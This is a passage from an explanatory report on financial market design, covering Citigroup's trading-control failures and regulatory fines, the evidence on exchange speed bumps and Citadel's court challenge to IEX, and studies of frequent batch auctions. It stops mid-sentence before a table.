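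Several limits were missing or too loose. The hard limit for each stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the incident. Its London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than 15% after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

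The monitoring also failed, even though the trading system raised 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and its replacements did not act on them. When the market fell, the replacements called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its first email about the alerts 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

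In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

Competition for speed doesn't explain these failures, because the basket was supposed to trade over several hours and a computer can compare its total value with a limit almost instantly. The trader responded to the pop-up more like programmers who approve a coding agent's dangerous command after seeing dozens of harmless ones. A warning that people can dismiss with one click gives little protection if they have stopped reading it.

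### What supervisors found in 2025

Citigroup was an extreme case, but other firms also had weak controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade their own money. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the sample included ten firms, many of which had improved their governance since a 2018 review. But the FCA found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse.

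Most of the firms understood their obligations but varied significantly in how well they met them, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists problems such as unclear responsibility for trading controls, incomplete test records and uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff. The FCA required two of the firms to confirm formally that they were making progress (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

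Ten firms are too few to describe the whole industry. Still, most of these weaknesses involve work that people have to do, such as testing systems and keeping records. A faster chip doesn't help with that work, or with judging whether a firm's limits are sensible. Loosening a limit saves no time, but a firm may do it to avoid false alarms, or leave a limit loose because nobody has looked at it for years.

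The SEC's rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, but the broker carries out the review itself. In 2011 Clark and Ranjan suggested that exchanges could audit whether brokers' limits were reasonable.

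## Do speed bumps reduce the pressure to be fast?

Compulsory checks put the same burden on every firm, but a firm still gains from being first. A speed bump, a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to orders, is meant to make being first less valuable. Whether it works depends on who has to wait. In a laboratory experiment, delaying everyone left spending on speed unchanged, while delaying only traders who take other people's quotes cut it by about a fifth. Speed bumps have often narrowed spreads on the exchanges that use them, but researchers disagree about their effect on the rest of the market.

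### Who has to wait?

Suppose a share's price jumps on another exchange at time zero. A sniper's order to buy at the old price reaches the exchange 20 microseconds later, and the market maker's message cancelling the old quote arrives after 50. With these invented times, each design works as follows:

| Design | Sniper's order takes effect (microseconds) | Old quote disappears (microseconds) | Winner |
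|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20 | 50 | Sniper |
| Everyone waits 350 | 370 | 400 | Sniper |
| Only traders who take quotes wait 1,000 | 1,020 | 50 | Market maker |
| Everyone waits a random time from 1,000 to 3,000 | 1,020 to 3,020 | 1,050 to 3,050 | Sniper, about 51% of the time |
| Everyone waits 350, but the exchange updates the quote itself | 370 | About 100 | Market maker |

A symmetric delay of fixed length, like an exchange's own checks, leaves the sniper 30 microseconds ahead.

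An asymmetric delay gives the market maker a head start. Eurex holds back any order that would trade immediately and lets cancellations and new quotes through. *Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019) explains that a sniper can't succeed if every market maker has time to cancel first, so the delay has to be longer than the market makers' speed disadvantage. Eurex chose one millisecond for options on German shares and three for options on French ones. According to *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024), the French delay is longer because French shares trade near London, so news of their prices takes longer to reach Eurex. Betfair, a British betting exchange, delays bets during live events by several seconds, which gives people time to withdraw their odds after a goal.

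With a random delay, a small lead hardly matters. If two snipers' orders are each held for between one and three milliseconds, the sniper whose order arrives 10 microseconds earlier wins only about 50.5% of the time. But a firm can improve its odds by sending the same order twice, since only one copy has to clear the delay first. Against a rival who sends one order at the same moment, it would win two times in three. Le Moign notes that random delays can encourage duplicate orders for this reason.

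The American exchange Investors Exchange (IEX) combines a delay with automatic repricing. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which takes 350 microseconds. Price data from other exchanges doesn't go through the coil. IEX's software uses this data to predict when a price is about to change, then updates or cancels old quotes whose owners have chosen this protection. Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling. Even if a sniper's signal took the shortest of these times and IEX's data took the longest, the news would reach IEX after 341 microseconds, before the sniper's order left the coil at 535.

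Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* that IEX's speed bump is asymmetric in practice, because the exchange can reprice certain resting orders immediately. People often call it symmetric because all orders go through the coil, but findings about symmetric delays may not apply to IEX.

### Do traders spend less on speed?

Trading firms rarely disclose what they spend on speed, and a firm may buy faster equipment for reasons unrelated to a speed bump. Khapko and Zoican's *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) therefore tested the question in a laboratory, with 56 management students at the University of Toronto. The researchers put the students in 16 groups of three and two groups of four, which stayed together for 32 rounds.

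In each round, every student received 10 or 20 laboratory coins, later converted into money, and decided how much to spend on a faster connection. The students then raced for a prize of 100 coins, which represented the profit from an out-of-date quote. The student whose order arrived first won the whole prize, unless a computer playing the market maker had already cancelled the quote.

The computer's cancellation and an order from a student who had spent nothing each took five seconds on average. Spending everything cut the student's average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the technology assigned to the group. Times varied at random, so a student with a faster average could still lose.

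The first four rounds were practice. Another four had no speed bump, and the remaining 24 had a bump of one, three or five seconds. The bump either delayed the computer as well as the students or delayed only the students. In half of these rounds its length was random, and each student might wait half the stated time, exactly that time or one and a half times as long. The share of their coins that students spent on speed was:

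| Speed bump | Fixed length | Random length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | – |
| Delays students and market maker | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Delays students only | 60.3% | 58.7% |

The asymmetric bumps reduced spending by about 20%, averaged over both kinds. Neither symmetric bump made a statistically significant difference. Longer asymmetric bumps had a larger effect. Among fixed-length asymmetric bumps, each additional two seconds lowered spending by about another 8%. The effect of length was strongest in the groups where speed was cheapest.

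The game's payoffs explain the pattern. In a group with the middle technology, each student starts with 10 coins. If nobody spends anything, the three students and the computer are equally fast, so each student has a 25% chance of winning 100 coins and keeps the original 10, for an expected total of 35. If all three spend everything, each has a 31% chance of winning and keeps nothing, for an expected total of 31. They would do better by agreeing not to spend. But if two students spend everything, the third can expect only 20 coins by spending nothing, compared with 31 by spending everything, so all three have a reason to spend.

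A symmetric delay of fixed length changes none of these numbers. With an asymmetric delay of five seconds, the computer cancels the quote before any student can arrive in 63% of rounds. If a student's rivals have spent everything, that student can then expect about 11 coins from spending everything too, or 14 from spending nothing. In the other 37%, the students still race one another, and the fastest is still the most likely to win.

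By this calculation, the longest bumps should have reduced spending on speed more than the students' choices suggest. The students had little practice, and 41% of them had never taken a finance course, so professional firms may respond more strongly. A real bump may also remove more of the reward for being fast, because automated market makers react at much more predictable speeds than the computer in the experiment. If nearly all of them need less than a millisecond to react, a one-millisecond delay would stop nearly all sniping on that exchange. Firms would still want speed to win races elsewhere and to reach the front of the queue at a given price.

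The students' choices didn't support Khapko and Zoican's prediction that a random symmetric speed bump would increase spending on speed. The prediction came from a model in which speed is worth more to a trader when luck delays a rival and less when luck delays the trader, and the first effect is larger.

Aoyagi's *Strategic Speed Choice by High-Frequency Traders under Speed Bumps* makes a similar prediction for a different reason. In its model, fast traders know that if they get faster, market makers will widen their spreads to protect themselves, which makes sniping less profitable. This gives fast traders a reason to hold back. A longer random delay makes market makers less sensitive to fast traders' speed, so they widen their spreads less in response, and fast traders invest more in speed. Aoyagi's related paper, *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with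 Intentional Delays* (2021), adds exchanges that compete for profit, and traders' demand for speed can again rise with the length of the delay.

The experiment doesn't refute Aoyagi, because its computer cancelled its quote but never chose a spread. The students therefore had no reason to worry that getting faster would make trading more expensive. It is still unknown whether random delays lead real firms to spend more or less on speed.

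### Does a delay leave time for checks?

A firm that spends less on speed will not necessarily check its orders more carefully. Aramian and Comerton-Forde tabulate seven studies of speed bumps. Six measure or model trading conditions, and one, an experiment by Khapko and Zoican, measures spending on speed. None measures whether firms ran more or better risk checks, so we have to infer the effect on checks from how each speed bump's design changes the race.

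As the earlier model predicted, a firm has no reason to restore a check when everyone faces the same fixed delay. The firm also cannot use IEX's delay to check an order after sending it, because a cancellation would have to travel through the same coil and could not overtake the order.

An asymmetric delay helps market makers most. If Eurex holds a sniper's order for three milliseconds, a market maker can spend 125 microseconds checking a new quote and still replace the old one in time. Snipers all wait equally long, so whoever skips the check still arrives first, although there is less to win. In the earlier example, a firm gained £0.80 a race by dropping its check and risked £0.30. The prize would have to fall from £2 to below £0.75 before the firm kept the check, so an asymmetric bump would need to spoil more than 62% of sniping opportunities, which a well-chosen delay might do.

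Random delays could help the snipers too. Suppose two equally fast snipers are each delayed by a random one to three milliseconds, and only one spends 125 microseconds on a check first. The sniper that checks would lose every race without the bump, but with it would win about 44% of the races in which the quote was still available. This benefit would shrink if the rival could send many copies of its order, so the exchange would also have to prevent duplicates or charge for them.

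These are predictions about incentives, and they assume that firms skip checks to save time. Firms can also have weak checks for reasons that a speed bump wouldn't affect, as Citigroup's mistaken sale showed.

### Two verdicts on the same Canadian exchange

Toronto's TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in September 2015. It exempted sufficiently large limit orders that joined the list of quotes without trading immediately. Two groups of researchers studied the change and disagreed about its effect.

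Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf concluded in 2017 that Alpha's delay had made trading more expensive. According to Le Moign, they found that spreads widened by 0.6 basis points. A likely reason is that the delay also protected market makers from ordinary large investors. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 3,000 shares and sends an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, one of which is Alpha. The orders on the other two trade first. A fast market maker sees those trades and cancels its quote on Alpha while the fund's third order is still waiting. The fund hasn't sniped anyone, but it can no longer buy some of the shares it saw on offer.

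Anderson, Andrews and colleagues studied the same exchange. In a 2018 version of their paper, they found that the redesign had no effect on market-wide spreads, but in the 2022 version they found a neutral to slightly positive effect. They attributed the improvement to small investors, who did more of their trading on Alpha after the change. Frequent users of the exchange also filled more of their orders.

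Neither result isolates the effect of the delay, because Alpha also set the minimum order size and switched to "inverted" fees when it introduced the speed bump. Inverted fees pay traders who take quotes and charge those who post them. Aramian and Comerton-Forde note that the new fees could have attracted small investors by themselves.

### What happened to options on Eurex?

Eurex introduced its asymmetric bump in June 2019 for options on French and German shares. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The French options provide a useful comparison because many also trade on Euronext, which had no such delay. Le Moign used every 2019 trade in these options that the data provider Refinitiv recorded. The trades covered options on 105 shares, of which 63 had options on both exchanges, 17 only on Eurex and 25 only on Euronext.

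For options that traded on both exchanges, spreads on Eurex fell by 8.5% and the quantity on offer at the best prices rose by 17.3%. High-frequency trading appeared to decline on Eurex and increase on Euronext, which suggests that some snipers moved to the exchange without a delay. Le Moign had to infer these traders' presence from the time stamps on trades, so this is only a rough indication.

Trading on Euronext also improved. Spreads fell by 7.2% and the quantity on offer rose by 23.7%. A model by Brolley and Cimon predicts the opposite, because snipers who leave the delayed exchange should make the other one riskier for market makers. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved to Euronext may have made its market more competitive.

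Something else may have improved both markets at once. Options traded only on Eurex provide a partial test, since the bump protected their market makers too. Le Moign found less high-frequency trading in these options but no change in their spreads or the quantity on offer. If protection from sniping were enough to improve prices, these options should have benefited.

France's financial regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers, studied the same change. According to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, it also found that trading conditions improved on both exchanges for options listed on both. For options that only Eurex offered, displayed spreads narrowed, but the spreads investors paid did not change significantly. The regulator found no change in trading volume on either exchange. A 2022 version of Le Moign's paper found an increase on both, while the 2024 version found a short-term fall of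 5.1% on Eurex.

Together, the studies make it likely that trading on Eurex itself became somewhat cheaper, but the size and cause of the improvement remain uncertain. Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

### Did IEX make American trading cheaper?

Edwin Hu, in a 2019 working paper for the SEC, found that spreads fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points when IEX became a registered exchange in 2016. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2020) also found narrower spreads across the American market. But IEX had been delaying orders since October 2013, when it was still a private trading venue. Registration gave its quotes a new legal status that required brokers to send orders there when it displayed the best price. The studies may therefore have measured the effect of registration as much as the effect of the delay.

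IEX was also small. Aramian and Comerton-Forde put its share of trading at 2.1%, and doubt that its experience shows what would happen if large exchanges adopted the same design. They conclude that speed bumps tend to improve prices on the exchange that has them, but that the evidence about the whole market is inconclusive, partly because exchanges often change several things at once, as TSX Alpha did.

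A delay that improves one exchange could harm others, because market makers there may have to widen their spreads if it drives snipers to them. In Brolley and Cimon's model, investors as a whole are worse off, partly because those who trade on the delayed exchange can't always complete their orders in time. Aramian and Comerton-Forde also warn that more venues with different delays could make it harder for brokers to find their customers the best price.

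Heavy rain disrupts the microwave links that the fastest firms use between Chicago and New York, and Shkilko and Sokolov found that spreads narrowed when this happened. Rain removes the advantage of a few firms without delaying everyone else, so it resembles a speed bump aimed at the fastest traders. Unlike an exchange's redesign, it doesn't come with new fees. The result supports the idea that sniping makes trading more expensive, though it can't show which kind of speed bump would work best.

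In February 2016 Aquis, a European exchange, banned firms that trade their own money from taking quotes, which for them amounts to an infinite speed bump. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a 2023 study by Qu in which spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and the quantity on offer at Europe's best prices doubled, with no harm to other exchanges. Baldauf and Mollner defend asymmetric bumps as fair because they don't discriminate by a trader's identity. That defence covers Eurex's delay, which applies to a type of order regardless of who sends it, but not Aquis's ban on a type of firm.

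### Exchanges that dropped a bump or never got one

Speed bumps remain uncommon. Le Moign lists three that exchanges abandoned, failed to get approved or had not switched on:

| Exchange | Who waits | Delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE American (US shares) | Everyone | 350 microseconds | Began in July 2017 and ended in November 2019 |
| Cboe EDGA (US shares) | Traders who take quotes | 4 milliseconds | The SEC rejected it in February 2020 |
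| ICE (gold and silver futures) | Traders who take quotes | 3 milliseconds | The CFTC accepted it in May 2019, but ICE had not introduced it by early 2024 |

NYSE American was disappointed with its results. It reported that its share of trading fell by 0.6%, its daily volume fell by 8% and its average spread widened by 40%. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show that the delay caused all of this, but the outcome is consistent with the theory that delaying everyone does little to protect market makers and gives traders a reason to go elsewhere.

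The SEC rejected Cboe's delay because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination or was sufficiently tailored to protecting market makers. It would have applied to everyone who took a quote at any time of day, including an ordinary investor with no interest in sniping. Later the same year, the SEC allowed IEX to apply its repricing to publicly displayed orders. IEX reprices orders only when its software predicts that the price will change.

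Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that exchanges also hesitate to add speed bumps for commercial reasons. High-frequency firms account for much of exchanges' trading, and therefore their income, and those firms can move to an exchange that has no delay. Speed bumps may thus be hardest to introduce on the largest exchanges, where they would affect the most races.

### Citadel's case against IEX

The trading firm Citadel Securities has fought IEX in court twice. It first challenged the SEC's 2020 decision on displayed share orders, and a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in 2022. IEX had shown that 24% of its trading took place in the 0.007% of the day when its software detected unstable prices, and the court accepted this as evidence that fast firms were targeting those moments.

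The second dispute concerned options. IEX applied in January 2025 to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond coil and a similar repricing tool. The SEC approved it on 18 September 2025, and Citadel asked the Eleventh Circuit appeals court in Atlanta to overturn the approval. Citadel had a large interest in the outcome because it handles about 30% of American trading in share options and is a leading high-frequency trader.

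The SEC had argued that options are especially vulnerable to sniping. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and similar securities, but about 1.5 million options on them. When the price of one share moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes, and snipers can trade against any quote it updates too late. Investors can trade shares off-exchange, where sniping is less common, but they have to trade these options on an exchange.

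Citadel replied that nobody had measured latency arbitrage in options. The evidence consisted largely of letters. Five market makers told the SEC that sniping was a common and costly problem. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce sniping, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. IEX also submitted evidence that market makers' spreads had nearly doubled in ten years, but spreads can widen for many reasons. Rosenbaum, the judge who wrote the opinion, held that the evidence was enough, because the law doesn't require the SEC to produce statistics and Citadel had offered no evidence that sniping wasn't happening.

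Citadel's objection about fairness is more substantial. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell an option for $1.00. If the option is about to be worth $1.05, IEX's tool withdraws or reprices the offer. If the option is about to be worth $0.95, the offer stays, and a buyer may pay $1.00 for it. The tool therefore protects market makers from losses on outdated prices but lets them keep the gains. Brokers generally have to send an order to the exchange that displays the best price, so Citadel argued that the rest of the market would be forced into a "rigged game".

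Rosenbaum acknowledged that IEX treats market makers differently, but noted that the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers have to keep offering prices in many options, which exposes them to a risk other traders don't face. If they are better protected, they may offer better prices to everyone. Other options exchanges already let market makers cancel quotes automatically after a burst of trading, often for every option on a given share, whereas IEX would update or cancel only those that were out of date.

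Citadel also warned that the tool would affect ordinary investors. IEX estimated that the tool would change quotes for much less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, but the figure for certain options was as high as 0.2%. Citadel argued that the SEC should have counted orders instead of time, because many investors might trade at the same busy moments. The court found no evidence of this, and accepted the SEC's reasoning that few people other than snipers can aim an order at a particular microsecond. An investor could still hit such a moment by chance, but rarely would.

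Citadel's remaining arguments were that other exchanges couldn't compete with IEX's protection, and that the tool would subsidize market makers that refused to invest in faster technology. Rosenbaum answered the first by pointing out that IEX's share of the stock market was about 3% after nine years. The second describes much of the purpose of a speed bump, since a market maker that can offer good prices without buying the fastest equipment has less reason to join the race.

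The Eleventh Circuit rejected Citadel's challenge on 29 May 2026. The court found that the SEC had considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, and Rosenbaum wrote that it didn't need to decide whether the SEC's view of competition was the best reading of that evidence. The court also stated that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrageurs, but that figure is a rough extrapolation from trading in London. The ruling makes it easier for other American exchanges to defend similar designs, but it is weak evidence that the designs work.

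IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, as OPRA (2026), which distributes American options prices, had announced in May. IEX's share exchange has grown in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2026, it handled more than 4% of all trading in US shares and about 8.5% of the trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the clearinghouse for American options. The options exchange has been open for only two months, which is too short to tell whether its market makers offer the better prices that the SEC expects.

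## Do batch auctions work better than speed bumps?

In theory, batch auctions do more than speed bumps to remove the advantage of being slightly faster. In a laboratory experiment, they reduced sniping and spending on speed. The evidence from real exchanges is less clear. After Taiwan's stock exchange gave up batch auctions in 2020, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, but researchers disagree about whether trading became more expensive overall.

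### How a frequent batch auction works

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges process orders in batches instead of one at a time. An exchange would divide the day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second. During each interval, traders could send, change or withdraw orders without seeing anyone else's. At the end, the exchange would treat all the orders as simultaneous and execute trades at the single price where supply equals demand.

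Suppose buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 and 50 more at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, and the remaining orders wait for the next auction. If buyers had wanted more than 50 shares at 10.00, the exchange could have chosen among them at random or given each a proportional share, but it would not have favored those who arrived earlier in the interval.

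Suppose an exchange holds a batch auction every 100 milliseconds. When news breaks, a sniper's order reaches the exchange immediately, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 100 microseconds later. Under continuous trading, the sniper wins every time. With batch auctions, the cancellation arrives before the next auction unless the news breaks in the last 100 microseconds, or one-thousandth, of the interval.

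Some market makers will be too slow to cancel even then, but snipers who arrive in the same interval have to compete on price. In the earlier race for 1,000 shares quoted at 101 pence but worth 103, the fastest sniper could buy them at 101. In a batch auction, a sniper who bids 101 loses to one who bids 102, and this competition pushes the price close to 103. The market maker then receives almost £1,030 instead of £1,010. An asymmetric speed bump doesn't offer this second protection, because the fastest sniper still buys at 101 if the market maker fails to cancel during its head start.

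Batch auctions also apply the same rule to everyone, which may make them easier to defend to regulators. The SEC rejected Cboe's plan to delay only traders who take quotes. A year later, in March 2021, it approved a plan by BYX, another Cboe exchange, to run batch auctions alongside its continuous order book.

### Faster arbitrage, but no smaller profits

Budish, Cramton and Shim tested whether competition alone eliminates the profits from sniping as firms get faster. They used prices from 2005 to 2011 for two investments that track the S&P 500, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Over an hour or a minute, the two prices move almost exactly together. Over a millisecond, they hardly move together, because news from one city has not yet affected prices in the other. During that gap, a trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

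The median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit from each gap barely changed, and the number of gaps depended mainly on how volatile the market was. Firms had to become much faster to capture the profits, but the total available did not shrink. It averaged about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

In 2005, the typical opportunity would still have been there after a firm ran a 10-millisecond check, but by 2011 more than half would have gone before the check finished.

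### Batch auctions in the laboratory

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, compared continuous markets with markets that held an auction every three seconds. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, they put 144 participants into 24 markets of six traders each, 12 of each kind.

Participants didn't have to react quickly themselves. Each chose whether to be a market maker, be a sniper or stay out, and a computer program carried out that choice. Market makers also chose their spread. Market makers and snipers could pay a fee for every second in which they used a faster connection, which cut their delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. The researchers varied how often the asset's value jumped, how often ordinary investors arrived and how much speed cost. In each cell below, the first figure is for continuous trading and the second for batch auctions:

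| Market conditions | Participants acting as snipers | Participants paying for speed | Narrowest spread on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 31% / 21% | 56% / 20% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Volatile, with few investors | 58% / 15% | 69% / 32% | 0.68 / 0.18 |
| Volatile, with more investors and costlier speed | 50% / 14% | 69% / 21% | 0.71 / 0.15 |

Batch auctions reduced the share of participants paying for speed by more than half in all three conditions. Spreads were also much narrower, and prices stayed closer to the asset's true value. Sniping fell a lot in the volatile markets, but the fall was only weakly significant in the calm ones.

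In theory, nobody should have paid for speed in the batch markets, but 20% to 32% of participants did. One reason may be that the intervals were short compared with the speed advantage participants could buy. A 0.4-second lead matters during about 13% of a three-second interval, compared with 0.1% in the example above. In the calm markets, the value jumped once every four seconds on average, by about 0.4 units. A lone fast sniper among slow market makers could therefore expect to earn about 0.13 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.013 units a second, slightly more than the 0.010 that speed cost. Fewer people might have paid if the interval had been longer or the lead smaller.

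Aldrich and López Vargas found two mistakes in their software. The batch exchange gave priority to earlier orders at the same price instead of choosing among them at random, and the batch traders' screens showed more about what others were doing. The first mistake gave traders an extra reason to buy speed, so it probably made batch auctions look slightly worse. A more important limitation is that each market had only one exchange, so nobody could leave a batch exchange for a continuous one.

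The effect looks larger than in Khapko and Zoican's speed bump experiment, where delaying only the snipers cut spending on speed by about a fifth. But the students in that experiment could buy different amounts of speed and couldn't become market makers, so we can't tell from these two results which remedy works better.

### Why studies of Taiwan disagree

Until March 2020, Taiwan's was the only one of the world's 20 largest stock exchanges that traded mainly in batches. It had already shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, which improved the market overall, according to Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*. On 23 March 2020, it switched to continuous trading. Two studies of the switch reached nearly opposite conclusions:

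| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | 100 of Taiwan's largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea | Taiwan's exchange with Hong Kong's |
| Main period | November 2019–January 2020 and May–July 2020 | The year before and the year after |
| Cost of trading | Rose 5.1% | Fell slightly |
| Shares on offer | Fell 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best price levels |
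| Volatility | Rose 5.4% | Fell 18% |
| Trading volume | Rose 5.8% | Rose 15% |

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, split the cost of trading into two parts. The first, the amount by which the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, rose by 36% under continuous trading. This part is larger when snipers are active. The second, which covers the market maker's remaining costs and profit, fell by 11%, perhaps because market makers could adjust their holdings at any time instead of once every five seconds. In the least-traded third of the stocks, the two changes cancelled out.

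Their percentages are slightly inconsistent. Given the levels before the switch, a 36% rise in the first part adds about 1.7 basis points and an 11% fall in the second removes about 1.9, so the total should have fallen slightly. This is probably because the researchers adjusted each stock's figures to a common scale and then converted the results back. The simple averages do show a rise, from 22.4 to about 23.5 basis points. The evidence that market makers became more exposed to faster traders is therefore stronger than the evidence that investors paid more.

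Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) has larger problems. As in its dispute with IEX, Citadel has a stake in the answer. It estimated the change in spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes, instead of measuring what investors paid. Even its highest estimate of the saving, 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, was only about 0.2 basis points of the value traded. The 15% rise in volume is also misleading, because it is the difference in percentage points between 95% growth in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong. Taiwan's volume ended up only about 8% higher than it would have been at Hong Kong's growth rate.

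Citadel's finding that more shares were on offer is harder to dismiss, because the increase was large and nothing similar happened in Hong Kong. It doesn't directly contradict Indriawan and colleagues, who counted only shares at the best prices. Large investors who need to trade at several prices may have benefited even if small investors did not.

A third study, by Riccò and Wang, supports the first. It also found lower spreads and less trading under Taiwan's batch auctions, according to *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022).

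In all three studies, the effects of the switch are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, which hit markets at about the same time. The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) explains that the exchange also introduced new kinds of orders on the day of the switch, including the "immediate or cancel" orders that snipers use elsewhere. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or half that for market makers, which probably makes many small sniping opportunities unprofitable, so a country without the tax might see a larger effect. Taiwan's intervals were also 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest, so waiting would do less harm under their design.

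### Europe's periodic auctions

Several European trading venues hold very short batch auctions during the day, called periodic auctions. These grew quickly after January 2018, when new EU rules limited "dark" trading, in which investors hide their orders until they trade. Markets Media's *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (2018) reports that the EU's markets regulator asked for evidence after complaints that traders were using the auctions to get around those limits.

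The complaints were at least partly right. *Quasi-dark trading* (Johann, Putniņš and colleagues, 2019) found that bans on dark trading moved some of it into periodic auctions. Britain's regulator concluded that the bans were not the only reason for periodic auctions' growth, according to WatersTechnology's *Dark Trading Caps Not Responsible for Periodic Auction Growth, Study Finds*.

The auctions still handled only about 1.5% of European trading in January 2019, and Cboe ran about 70% of that, according to figures in Eibelshäuser and Smetak. The auctions' share may be quite different now.

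Periodic auctions also differ from the proposal in ways that make them a poor test of it. They run beside continuous markets instead of replacing them. At Cboe's European auction, then run by Bats, trades could take place only between the best buying and selling prices in Europe (Markets Media), so the auction relied on other exchanges to set prices. Many venues also let a broker's orders trade with each other first, so price alone doesn't decide who trades (Markets Media, in a separate article).

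Studies of periodic auctions have found different effects. Johann and colleagues found that the shift away from dark trading had a negligible effect on liquidity and price accuracy. In *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, Zhang and Ibikunle associate periodic auctions with a significant decline in both. An earlier version of their work, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, linked the auctions to better liquidity and smaller losses for market makers, and attributed the overall decline to the restrictions on dark trading. The effects of the auctions and the restrictions are hard to separate because the restrictions caused much of the growth in auctions.

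### Could traders race to each deadline?

Batch auctions don't eliminate the advantage of speed, because traders have a reason to wait until just before the deadline, so that their orders reflect the latest news, and faster traders can wait longer. With ten auctions a second, a 100-microsecond lead matters for a total of one millisecond each second. Longer intervals between auctions would reduce this further but make investors wait longer to trade. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite two studies that tried to find the best balance, and both favored roughly two auctions a second.

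Waiting could also make prices slower to absorb news. Indriawan and colleagues found that prices did not clearly absorb news faster after Taiwan's exchange abandoned its five-second intervals, so a tenth of a second seems unlikely to do much harm. Jagannathan (2022), in *Tail Expectation and Imperfect Competition in Limit Order Book Markets*, took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices, and one-minute batches made crashes less severe. But this method assumes that traders would send the same orders under either system, even though batching is meant to change what they do.

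Eibelshäuser and Smetak raise a less obvious objection about traders with private information. Suppose a seller has two shares to sell in an auction and knows that either one or two buyers will come, with equal probability. Buyers tend to know something, so the shares are worth 1 each if one buyer comes and 2 each if two come. A seller who asks 1 for the first share and 2 for the second breaks even. The seller does better by asking 1.5 for the first share, which brings a gain of 0.5 whenever only one buyer comes.

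Offering a share at 1.4 is risky for a rival because nobody can see how many buyers there are. If one buyer comes, the rival gains 0.4. If two come, they buy the shares offered at 1.4 and 1.5 for 1.5 each, and the rival loses 0.5 because the share is worth 2. The rival would lose money on average, so the higher price remains. In a continuous market, a seller could adjust the price of the second share after seeing the first buyer.

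In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, this extra cost can exceed the savings from ending latency arbitrage if trading is heavy and much of it comes from people with private information. They propose letting traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction, which would remove the extra cost in their model but make orders more complicated.

### Why exchanges that sell speed keep the race going

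Investors might also leave for continuous exchanges, where they can trade immediately and know right away whether their orders were filled. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, predict instead that in the United States, narrower spreads would attract investors to a batch exchange. They argue that exchanges avoid the design because it would eventually cost them money.

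American exchanges earn very little from trading itself, because brokers can easily send an order to a cheaper exchange. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the average fee in 2015 was $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges earn more by selling speed. Only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers, and a firm that wants to win races there has to pay for it. The three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from renting out such space, known as colocation, and selling fast data. If this income grew by 10% a year, it reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

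The researchers' model shows what happens when exchanges can choose between continuous trading and batches. With three exchange groups and six fast trading firms, their profits as a share of what sniping is worth under continuous trading would be:

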